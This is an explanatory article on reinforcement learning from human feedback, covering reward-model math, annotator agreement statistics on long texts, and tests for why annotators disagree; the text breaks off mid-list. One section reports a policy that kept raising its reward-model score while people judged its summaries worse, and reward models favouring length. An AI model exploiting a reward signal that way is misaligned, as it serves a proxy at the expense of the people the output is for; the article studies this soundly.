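# Noisy human comparisons of long texts and the stability of reward models trained on them

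## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people judge to be good. People first compare pairs of texts, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. During training, the reward model scores the language model's output in place of people. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summaries, and OpenAI later used it for general requests with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

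The human comparisons behind the reward are noisy. In that project, two trained annotators comparing the same pair of answers chose the same winner 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. A text of a paragraph or more can be good in some respects and bad in others, which gives readers more reasons to disagree.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are shown two outputs and asked which is better because they are inconsistent when giving marks out of ten. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

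### From two answers to a score

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain the treatment options for type 2 diabetes to someone newly diagnosed. Answer A is 600 dense words and covers diet, exercise and every class of drug with its side effects. Answer B is as long, warmer and easier to follow, but skips some of the side effects. An annotator reads both and picks A, and that choice is recorded as a comparison label. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how strong their preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers usually reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training.

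Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together. Ranking has a drawback for long texts, because an annotator who misreads one of nine answers can get up to eight pairs wrong.

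The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score *r*. To connect scores to labels, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 which assumes that the chance of preferring one text depends only on the difference between the two scores (the margin):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

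If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.7, the margin is 0.8 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. Written as a loss to minimise, with *w* for the text the annotator chose and *l* for the one they rejected, this is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

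averaged over all pairs. In the example, a label for A costs 0.37 and a label for B costs 1.17. The slope of the loss matters as much as its size. A label for A pushes the margin up with a force of 0.31, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.69, so one contrary label outweighs two confirming ones. The forces balance when 69% of labels favour A. Given enough labels on a pair, then, the fitted margin reproduces the split among annotators, and the loss contains nothing about why the minority voted as it did. Most pairs get only one label, so in practice the reward model can pick up the split only from other pairs that resemble this one.

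Adding the same constant to every score does not change the formula's result, so raw scores from two separately trained reward models are not comparable until someone fixes a common zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula predicts that about 84% will prefer A to C. The real share may differ, particularly if readers like A over B for its completeness and B over C for its tone. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists ways human preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. They drift, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions. The last two seem most worrying for long texts.

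### From the score to the policy

Developers next train a language model called the policy, which starts as a copy of a model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. These projects use proximal policy optimization (PPO). InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so annotators' mistakes affect it only through the reward model.

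The score is not the entire reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, sets the reward out in full:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy and π_start the model before this training. The logarithm is large when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did. Its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and β scales the penalty for that movement. The penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

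The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy in the summarization project had a KL divergence of 18 with β at 0.05, so the penalty lowered its reward by 0.9 points on average. Its summaries were under 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The penalty adds up over tokens, but the reward model gives one score per text, so the same divergence per token produces a penalty fifteen times as large in a 600-token answer as in a 40-token summary. A β tuned on short texts therefore cannot be assumed to suit long ones.

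### Three meanings of a stable reward model

*Retraining stability* is how little the scores change when developers train the reward model again with another random seed or another sample of labels. The summarization team trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best version, because the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer both affected the result. Ouyang and colleagues instead split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on annotators whose labels were in the training set to 69.6% on the others. The small drop is reassuring, but two reward models can have equal accuracy and still disagree about which texts are good.

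*Input stability* is how little a score changes when someone rewords a text without altering its meaning or quality. If answer A drops from 1.5 to 0.6 because an editor swapped a few synonyms, it now loses to B even though it is no worse than before. In a related test from the summarization project, annotators made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edits made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. Because the edits changed quality, they don't test input stability directly, but they do show the score following length where readers did not.

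*Training stability* means that the policy improves smoothly against the reward model, without collapse, sudden drift or rising scores for worse text. The summarization team trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

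A reward model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if annotators as a group favour long answers, a model retrained on fresh labels will reliably reproduce that bias.

### Where human comparisons still enter training

Human comparisons no longer supply the whole training signal. In mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward correctness directly. Lambert's *Lecture 8* places preferences in areas with no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Much long-form writing falls into this category, but even here other language models now supply many of the labels. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that these labels cost under a cent per prompt, while a human label costs one to ten dollars or more.

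Human labels are still used even though AI labels cost less. Lambert describes leading laboratories as still treating human preference data as a competitive advantage, and says that automated evaluation also needs people to anchor it. He repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about the two sources, that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that holds, efforts to improve human data should focus on noise, which more labels and better procedures can reduce. The evidence for current practice is thin, however. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

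### Error, disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose the instructions for the diabetes pair put accuracy first, and answer B gives a wrong dose in its fifth paragraph. An annotator who skims, likes the opening and picks B has made a *label error*, because the same person would choose A after reading both answers carefully under those instructions.

Suppose the dose is now correct. Two careful annotators might still choose differently, one picking A because it is complete and the other picking B because a frightened patient would actually finish it. *Disagreement* means that different people give the same pair different labels, and here neither has made a mistake. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a real example from the Reddit summaries, showing a pair on which annotators split 11 to 11 beside one on which they were unanimous.

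*Inconsistency* is when one person gives different labels to the same or an equivalent pair. For example, an annotator might choose A on Monday, then choose B on Friday when the same two answers appear in reverse order. One of the labels may be an error, the answers may be so close that either choice is fair, or the annotator's standards may have changed. The summarization team worried about this last possibility, which they called "labeler drift", so they included a standard kind of comparison in most batches and found that the preference rate stayed roughly constant.

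A second careful reading can correct a label given after skimming, but it can't resolve a disagreement over whether completeness or readability matters more. In that case, developers have to decide whose priority counts or keep both labels. Comparison data rarely separate these two kinds of disagreement. The summarization researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 95% of those they had discussed. These may not have been the same comparisons, and discussion persuades people as well as correcting mistakes, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much of the disagreement was error.

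### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters easy formats, since two people choosing at random between two options will match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With 70% observed and 50% expected, kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

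Correcting for chance agreement can remove an apparent difference between two studies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. In the summarization project that followed, researchers agreed 73% of the time when picking the better of two. Chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two, assuming people use the options equally often, so the kappas are 0.47 and 0.46.

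Ties also change chance agreement. If annotators answer "A" 40% of the time, "B" 40% and "tie" 20%, chance agreement falls to 36%, and the same 70% raw agreement now gives a kappa of 0.53 instead of 0.40. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels and ordered scales, where a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "A much better" can count less than one between "A" and "B".

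None of these measures separates error from legitimate difference. If every pair in a dataset has one right answer and each annotator independently misses it 16% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 73% of pairs. They will also agree on about 73% if nobody errs but 54% of the pairs divide careful readers evenly according to taste. Kappa is 0.46 in both cases. Asking the same annotators to judge the pairs twice would distinguish the two cases. Careless annotators would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, while annotators with settled tastes would mostly repeat their first choice.

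## Measuring how far annotators agree on long texts

The agreement rates of a little over 70% in OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT projects, equivalent to a kappa of about 0.45 if nobody called a tie, are a poor guide to long texts. The summaries were very short. InstructGPT's prompts were more varied: 45.6% called for open-ended writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 4.2% for summaries. Agreement on the longest answers could be much lower than the average over that mixture. Ouyang and colleagues also hired their 40 contractors using a screening test, which probably raised agreement.

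### Experts comparing research reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured agreement on much longer texts. They studied deep research systems, which search the scientific literature and answer a question with a long, cited report. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts read the same three reports, each by a different system from a pool of six, and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking compares three pairs of reports, so both experts judged 600 pairs in total. A ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and, at the average wage of $31 an hour, cost about $25, or $8 per pair judged.

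The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Chance agreement depends on how often they called ties. If they did so between 10% and 33% of the time, kappa would be between 0.23 and 0.33, well below the early OpenAI figures. The sampling error on the 55.0% is about four points either way, or perhaps seven, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

Much of the shortfall may come from ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs earn half credit, but this can't be right as described, because half credit would raise agreement to at most 77.5% even if all the disagreements (45% of pairs) were of this kind. They may have given full credit instead, which would produce 82.9% if 27.9% of pairs were of this kind and the other 17.1% were outright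 reversals. This is a guess, but if it is correct, the experts agreed on about 76% of pairs once those with a tie against a winner are excluded, which is close to the older figures. For a developer who discards ties before training, the 17.1% matters far more than the 45%.

### Ranking systems is easier than ranking reports

Hwang and colleagues collected these labels to check an automatic judge, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave each report four scores and averaged them. Their correlations compare the model with people, so they are only indirect evidence of how far people agree with each other.

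On individual pairs, the judge matched an expert's preference 51.6% of the time, slightly less often than a second expert did. To compare whole orderings, Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 when they averaged over all of a system's reports and compared the orderings of the six systems. On the pairs where the experts agreed, these values rose to 0.36 and 0.60.

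Averaging helps because independent mistakes cancel. If annotators prefer the better system's report only 60% of the time, a majority of 100 comparisons will still favour that system about 97% of the time. Labels that are good enough for a leaderboard can therefore be poor for a reward model, which is trained to rank two particular answers to the same prompt, usually from one label per pair.

Averaging does not remove a systematic error. The experts ranked one system, Elicit, fifth of six, while the judge ranked it second. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where experts agreed. Six systems make only 15 pairs, so moving one system has a large effect. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their formatting was partly responsible. They had converted every report to a common layout to limit stylistic bias, and that layout differed from Elicit's usual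 one.

### Asking about one quality at a time

It is hard to tell from an overall preference which qualities led to it. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which experts judged each quality separately before ranking the reports. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated on a five-point scale whether the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations behind five to eight central claims. These extra steps doubled the time needed for three reports to about 90 minutes.

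In the "near-expert" experiment, four experts each judged reports on five existing questions in or near their own field, giving 60 pairs. In the "deep-expert" experiment, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. The table shows how often the report that the judge scored higher on a quality was also the one the expert preferred overall, and how often it was the one the expert rated higher on that quality. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

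| Judge's score | Near-expert: overall preference | Near-expert: own rating | Deep-expert: overall preference | Deep-expert: own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

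The gains on coverage are large enough to take seriously even with so few pairs. To find out which report covers more, it is better to ask directly, because the overall preference is nearly useless as a substitute. Citation precision barely changed, perhaps because the experts and the judge were often checking different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the organisers had selected in advance. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% on whether a given citation supported it.

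Only one expert judged each question, so these experiments don't test whether two people would also agree more often about coverage than about overall quality.

### More expertise did not bring more agreement

The deep experts agreed with the judge less often than the near-experts did on overall preference, 57.3% against 65.0%. Hwang and colleagues infer that language models can imitate a general researcher's assessment but not yet a specialist's. The evidence for this is thin, because a gap of 7.7 points is well within sampling error with 60 and 75 pairs. The two experiments also used different questions, and the deep-expert experiment used Falcon in place of Elicit. That change should, if anything, have raised agreement, because Elicit had caused problems elsewhere.

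A second follow-up is more informative about the kind of disagreement. Hwang and colleagues took the ten questions from each experiment on which expert and judge had disagreed most, and asked the experts to revisit 151 disputed relevance judgements. Each expert saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, then chose to keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

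An expert who switches seems to be admitting a label error, whereas an answer of "subjective" suggests legitimate disagreement. On that reading, the specialists made fewer errors, and most of their disagreements with the judge were differences of judgement. The exact proportions deserve little weight, since an expert who is unsure of the topic may be easier to persuade. The significance test (p = 0.004) also treats the 151 disputes as independent, although they came from just 20 questions.

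### Close pairs and distinct pairs

Agreement also depends on which texts annotators compare. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for subsets of the six systems, using the experts' overall ranking to decide which systems were close in quality.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
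| One high, one middling, one low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One high, one low | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Agreement ranged from 55% to 73%, even though the experts and instructions were the same throughout. Only about 40 of the 600 text pairs compare any given two systems, so the agreement figure for those systems could easily be off by 15 points. Still, the direction of the difference fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts more agreement when the texts' scores are further apart. If each of two annotators independently picks text A with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 50% when the scores are equal, 61% when they differ by 1 and 79% when they differ by 2.

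An agreement rate therefore partly measures how hard the pairs are to judge. Hwang and colleagues list three other benchmarks for research reports, with expert agreement of 68%, 68.4% and 84%, each covering only three or four systems. They attribute their own lower figure partly to ties and partly to the similar quality of several systems. Agreement may also fall as a policy improves and its answers become uniformly good, and a developer could mistake this for less careful annotation.

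### Does length itself lower agreement?

Annotators may agree less on longer texts because there are more places to miss a mistake and more qualities to weigh against each other. But a longer text also provides more evidence of which writer is better, which should help careful readers agree, so the net effect is not obvious.

Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, give the most direct comparison. Their stories, written by people and by language models, came in three styles: everyday stories of five sentences, fiction cut to ten sentences, and news stories of around twenty sentences or more. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relatedness to the title, logicality and interestingness. Xie and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each worker's score with the average of the other two. On coherence, the correlation was 0.81 for the five-sentence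 stories, 0.70 for the ten-sentence ones and 0.54 for the news. The correlations fell in the same order on all five qualities.

A second group of 15 university volunteers rated a new set of stories, and the pattern weakened. Agreement was higher for the ten-sentence stories than for the five-sentence ones on coherence, relatedness and interestingness. News had the lowest or joint lowest agreement on four of the five qualities.

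News reports differ from five-sentence anecdotes in more than length, and correlations also shrink when texts are close in quality, however carefully people read. The writers' average coherence scores spanned 1.2 points for news and 2.0 for the ten-sentence fiction, which could explain part of the drop in correlation from fiction to news. A narrower range can't explain why the crowd workers' correlation dropped from everyday stories to fiction, because scores for the everyday stories spanned only 1.5 points, less than for fiction.

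Reading time may matter more than either. Xie and colleagues set the pay for a batch of seven stories according to how long they thought it would take. At their hourly rate, the pay covered about 10 minutes for a batch of everyday stories and 18 for a batch of news stories, although the news stories were roughly eight times as long. Workers who kept to that schedule would have had to read the news far faster. If they skimmed, the lower agreement reflects label error that more time could have prevented.

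Annotators do not always agree on short texts either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, studied reviews, Reddit posts and emails that averaged 91 to 126 words. Two trained raters compared each pair, taking about six minutes per case. Their agreement was 0.65 on quality, 0.61 on relevance and 0.63 on how well the text matched a particular user's writing. The paper does not name the statistic, but if these are raw agreement rates, kappa is only 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as for the experts reading full research reports.

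Length plausibly lowers agreement, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and the same two systems, request answers of 100, 400 and 1,600 words, and give the same annotators enough time to read everything. Experimenters could also plant one defect in both the short and the long version of an answer, such as the wrong dose in the diabetes example, and count how many annotators miss it. This would measure error directly, whereas ordinary agreement rates mix error with any extra disagreement about what a long answer should contain.

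### From agreement to an error rate

Developers usually want to know how many of their labels are wrong. Agreement can answer that question under strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has one correct answer, there are no ties, and each annotator independently finds the correct answer with probability *a*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *q* is

$$q = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

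and solving for *a* gives

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2q-1}}{2}$$

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 71.4% agreement among experts who had to pick the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*). This gives 2*a* − 1 = √(2 × 0.714 − 1) ≈ 0.654, so the accuracy *a* is about 0.83 and the error rate about 17%. The error rate is lower than the 28.6% disagreement rate because a mistake by either annotator alone produces a disagreement. An accuracy of 0.17 would give the same agreement rate, so the calculation also assumes that annotators do better than chance.

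The formula does not hold when annotators can call a tie, because there are then two wrong answers. It gives an accuracy of 66% for Hwang and colleagues' 55.0% agreement. If mistakes split evenly between the two wrong answers, agreement is *a*² + (1 − *a*)²/2 and the accuracy is 71%. That estimate is also doubtful, because an annotator who should have picked A is more likely to call a tie than to pick B.

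Shared biases are more dangerous because they make inaccurate labels look accurate. Suppose every annotator wrongly prefers a long, padded answer on 20% of pairs, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest. They will agree on 86% of pairs. The formula then gives an accuracy of 92%, but the true figure is 72%. Double annotation by the same kind of annotator will not reveal this error, however many pairs it covers.

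The formula also overestimates accuracy when pairs vary in difficulty, though by less. If accuracy is 98% on half the pairs and 60% on the other half, the average is 79%, but the formula gives 85%.

The most serious problem is that some pairs have no single right answer. If careful readers split evenly on 57% of pairs and agreed on the rest, annotators who never made mistakes would also agree 71.4% of the time, and an "error rate" of 17% would be meaningless.

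The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on which of these two accounts is true. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, which they decided by majority vote among at least three experts. If readers really do divide evenly on 57% of pairs, that limit is correct, because no model can predict the majority vote on those pairs better than chance. If the disagreement comes from independent errors, a majority of three is right 92% of the time, so a model that had learned the correct answers would match 92% of the labels. A reward model stuck at 70% would be near its limit in the first case but could improve by about 22 percentage points in the second.

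Three labels per pair can't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that all three annotators will agree on 57% of pairs. With five labels per pair, independent error predicts that all five annotators will agree on 39% of pairs, while evenly divided taste predicts 46%. Real data will contain some of each, but a few hundred pairs with five labels would show which account is closer.

### A procedure for measuring agreement

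To measure agreement, two people can independently label each pair in a random sample of those that will train the reward model. The sample should include pairs that look easy or hopeless, because removing either kind changes the result. With agreement near 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way for 400 pairs and 9 for 100. If annotators rank several answers at once, the sample should be drawn by prompt and the margin based on the number of prompts, because one misread answer affects several pairs. It also helps to vary which annotators label the same pairs, so that the result doesn't depend on two people who happen to share a taste.

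The next step is to have some annotators judge a pair again with the two texts in reverse order. A delay of a week or more makes them less likely to remember their first choice. Lv and colleagues randomised which report appeared on which side, so that a preference for one side would not favour any system on average. That preference can still make individual labels wrong, and the repeated judgements show how often it does.

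Suppose annotators judge 200 pairs twice, the second time in reverse order, and choose the same text both times on 150. On the other 50, they choose whichever text comes first on 40 pairs and whichever comes second on 10. Random inconsistency should split those 50 about evenly, so the excess of 30 suggests that position decided about 15% of the judgements. The other 20 reflect carelessness, close calls or changing standards. Comparing this 25% rate of self-contradiction with the rate of disagreement between annotators helps to separate error from lasting differences in taste.

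A useful report separates out ties by giving four shares that add up to 100%: both annotators chose the same winner, both called a tie, one called a tie while the other chose a winner, and they chose opposite winners. Readers can then calculate agreement under any rule for counting ties, which would prevent the confusion over 55.0% and 82.9%. The share of opposite winners is the most relevant to a reward model trained without ties.

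Finally, developers should report how difficult the pairs were. At a minimum, this means naming the systems that wrote the texts, describing any filtering, and giving agreement separately for each pair of systems. Developers who already have a reward model fitted to other labels can also group pairs by its predicted margin. Low agreement is expected at small margins. It is more interesting where the model predicts a clear winner, because either the annotators are missing something or the model has learned a preference that many of them don't share.

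## Finding out why annotators disagree

An agreement rate of 70% can result from careless reading, unclear instructions or readers who want different things from an answer. A developer has to know the cause to choose a remedy. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random disagreement, which comes from momentary inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, which comes from ambiguous guidelines or annotators' stable biases. Repeated judgements reveal random disagreement, but annotators will repeat an answer whether it reflects a stable bias or a considered opinion, so distinguishing those two requires further tests.

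Setting ties aside first also helps. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, human annotators gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 10%. On the other 46%, one annotator called a tie and the other chose an idea.

### Different weights on the same qualities

Two annotators can see the same strengths and weaknesses and still choose different texts. Let *d_k* be how much better answer A is than answer B on quality *k*, and *w_k* the weight an annotator gives to that quality. If annotators simply add up the qualities, they choose A when

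$$\sum_k w_k d_k > 0$$

Suppose text A scores 2 points higher than text B on completeness and 2 points lower on clarity. An annotator who gives completeness 60% of the weight and clarity 40% puts A ahead by 0.4 points and picks A, while one who reverses those weights puts B ahead by 0.4 points and picks B.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, found splits of this kind among experts. They hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields to compare pairs of answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. The experts made 260 judgements and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In the four fields with more than one expert, kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, with each figure based on only 20 questions.

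One question was how a speaker can produce several frequencies at once. A physics expert rejected the answer that compared sound to colliding ocean waves, because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Another preferred that answer because the comparison made it easy to picture. They probably agreed about what each answer contained.

Readers of narrative writing can also weight its qualities differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.070 on texts by frontier models. Two of the annotators relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to many qualities. However, the texts were close in quality, and close pairs produce low agreement even when annotators weight qualities the same way.

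A developer can test whether annotators weigh qualities differently by asking them which text is more accurate, which is more complete and which is clearer before asking which is better overall. If two annotators agree on the separate questions but disagree on the overall one, they are weighing the qualities differently. With enough labels per person, the developer can also estimate each annotator's weights from half of their labels and use them to predict the other half. If personal weights predict no better than one set of weights shared by all annotators, the apparent differences are probably noise.

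### Missing subject knowledge

An annotator who can't check a claim has to judge the answer by something else. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, and ease of understanding was decisive equally often in both groups' explanations.

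This comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups judged different questions. The experts also wrote explanations about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy, and their form included direct questions about factual errors and missing information. WebGPT's annotators could skip the explanation.

A better test is to show non-experts a pair of answers, record their choice, then give them a short, verified note on the disputed fact and let them choose again. A control group should get a note about a fact that both answers state correctly. If both groups change their minds equally often, they are reacting to the interruption rather than the information.

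### Reading load and fatigue

To compare two 600-word answers, annotators must remember the first while reading the second. They may skim, or judge mostly on the openings. Low pay makes these shortcuts more tempting, as with the news-story raters described in the previous section. Even Xu and colleagues' experts received only $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

The evidence that reading load causes disagreement is mixed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which parts of two responses people read while choosing between them. Agreement was higher when annotators re-read text, but lower when they followed long paths that looped back over it. Annotators who read less of a response did not disagree more. Annotators may loop back because the pair is difficult, in which case discouraging looping would not reduce disagreement.

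That last result offers limited reassurance, because annotators who all skip the final paragraphs can agree with one another while missing the same mistake. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) also found that text length did not explain large differences between three annotators, but they were rating how subjective a single text was, which requires less memory than comparing two.

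The developer can get more direct evidence by planting an error near the start of an answer for some annotators and near the end for others. If fewer annotators catch the late error, some aren't reading the whole answer or aren't remembering it. To detect fatigue, the developer can randomise the order of pairs so that the same pair comes early in some sessions and late in others. If fatigue matters, annotators should miss errors more often later in their sessions.

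### Surface cues such as length

Annotators can assess length, headings and a confident tone more quickly than accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' data, always picking the longer answer would match an expert's choice 68% of the time. Of the automatic measures they tried, only a fine-tuned GPT-3 did better, at 69%. The experts matched one another about 80% of the time.

However, WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer only 57% of the time when they compared two model answers, and 52% when they compared a model's answer with a person's. The median answer in the expert data was also only 75 words long. At that length, extra words often add something the reader needs, so experts could favour longer answers without caring about length itself.

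To separate the effect of length from that of content, the developer pads one text, A, with sentences that repeat or introduce what it already says. Half the annotators compare the original pair, and the rest compare the pair with the padded A. If A wins 50% of the time in its original form and 62% when padded, the padding raised its win rate by 12 percentage points. Removing headings from both texts tests the effect of formatting in the same way.

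Because a shared liking for length or headings raises agreement, these tests should include pairs on which annotators agreed.

### Vague instructions

The instruction "choose the more helpful answer" is open to interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same pair again won't reveal the problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotator, also lists unclear task formulation as a source of inconsistent labels.

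A developer can ask annotators to explain in their own words what would make one answer better. For firmer evidence, the developer can give a random half of the annotators fuller instructions that name the intended reader and rank the criteria. If these annotators agree with each other more than the rest do, some of the disagreement came from different understandings of the task. But the original labels weren't necessarily wrong, because fuller instructions also replace the annotators' priorities with the developer's.

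### Plain mistakes

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them skipped a paragraph, mixed up the two answers or clicked the wrong button. The most direct way to find such mistakes is to show annotators their disagreements and ask what happened.

*ToxiREX* (2026) examined why annotators disagreed on labels describing toxic comments. Annotators could mark a disagreement as an error, as subjective, or as "orthogonal", meaning that both labels were correct. Before this review, they gave the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The Allen Institute's experts did a similar review of cases where they had disagreed with an automatic judge.

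People may change their labels in such a review to avoid an argument, so they shouldn't learn which label the majority chose. Trick items avoid this problem but catch only gross carelessness, and an annotator could pass all of them and still miss a wrong dose. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were, included pairs of identical responses as trick items.

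### Preferences made up on the spot

Annotators who have never thought about a question may have no preference until they have to choose a label, and then choose based on whatever they happen to notice. Psychologists have studied such constructed preferences for decades, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for them in RLHF annotation.

In Wu's experiment, 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. For four of each person's comparisons, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

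This is weaker evidence of made-up preferences than it seems. The page showed one response on its own, without an A or B label, so participants may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked. Wu didn't test whether they would make the same choice again. The experiment gives a better reason to distrust written explanations, including those that Xu and colleagues analysed, because people readily explain choices they never made.

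Repeating the comparison is a better test of whether a preference exists. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Labels of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on labels of "much better". Ten people is a small sample, but asking annotators how strong their preference is adds almost no work and may identify many of the labels they would not repeat.

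An unstable choice can still contain information. If someone picks A 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A, and training on their labels can be reasonable. It is less reasonable if their choice depends on which answer comes first.

### Consistency tests on ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They divide responses into four types:

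- A **non-attitude** comes from someone who has no preference but answers anyway.
- A **constructed preference** depends on what the annotator notices at the time.
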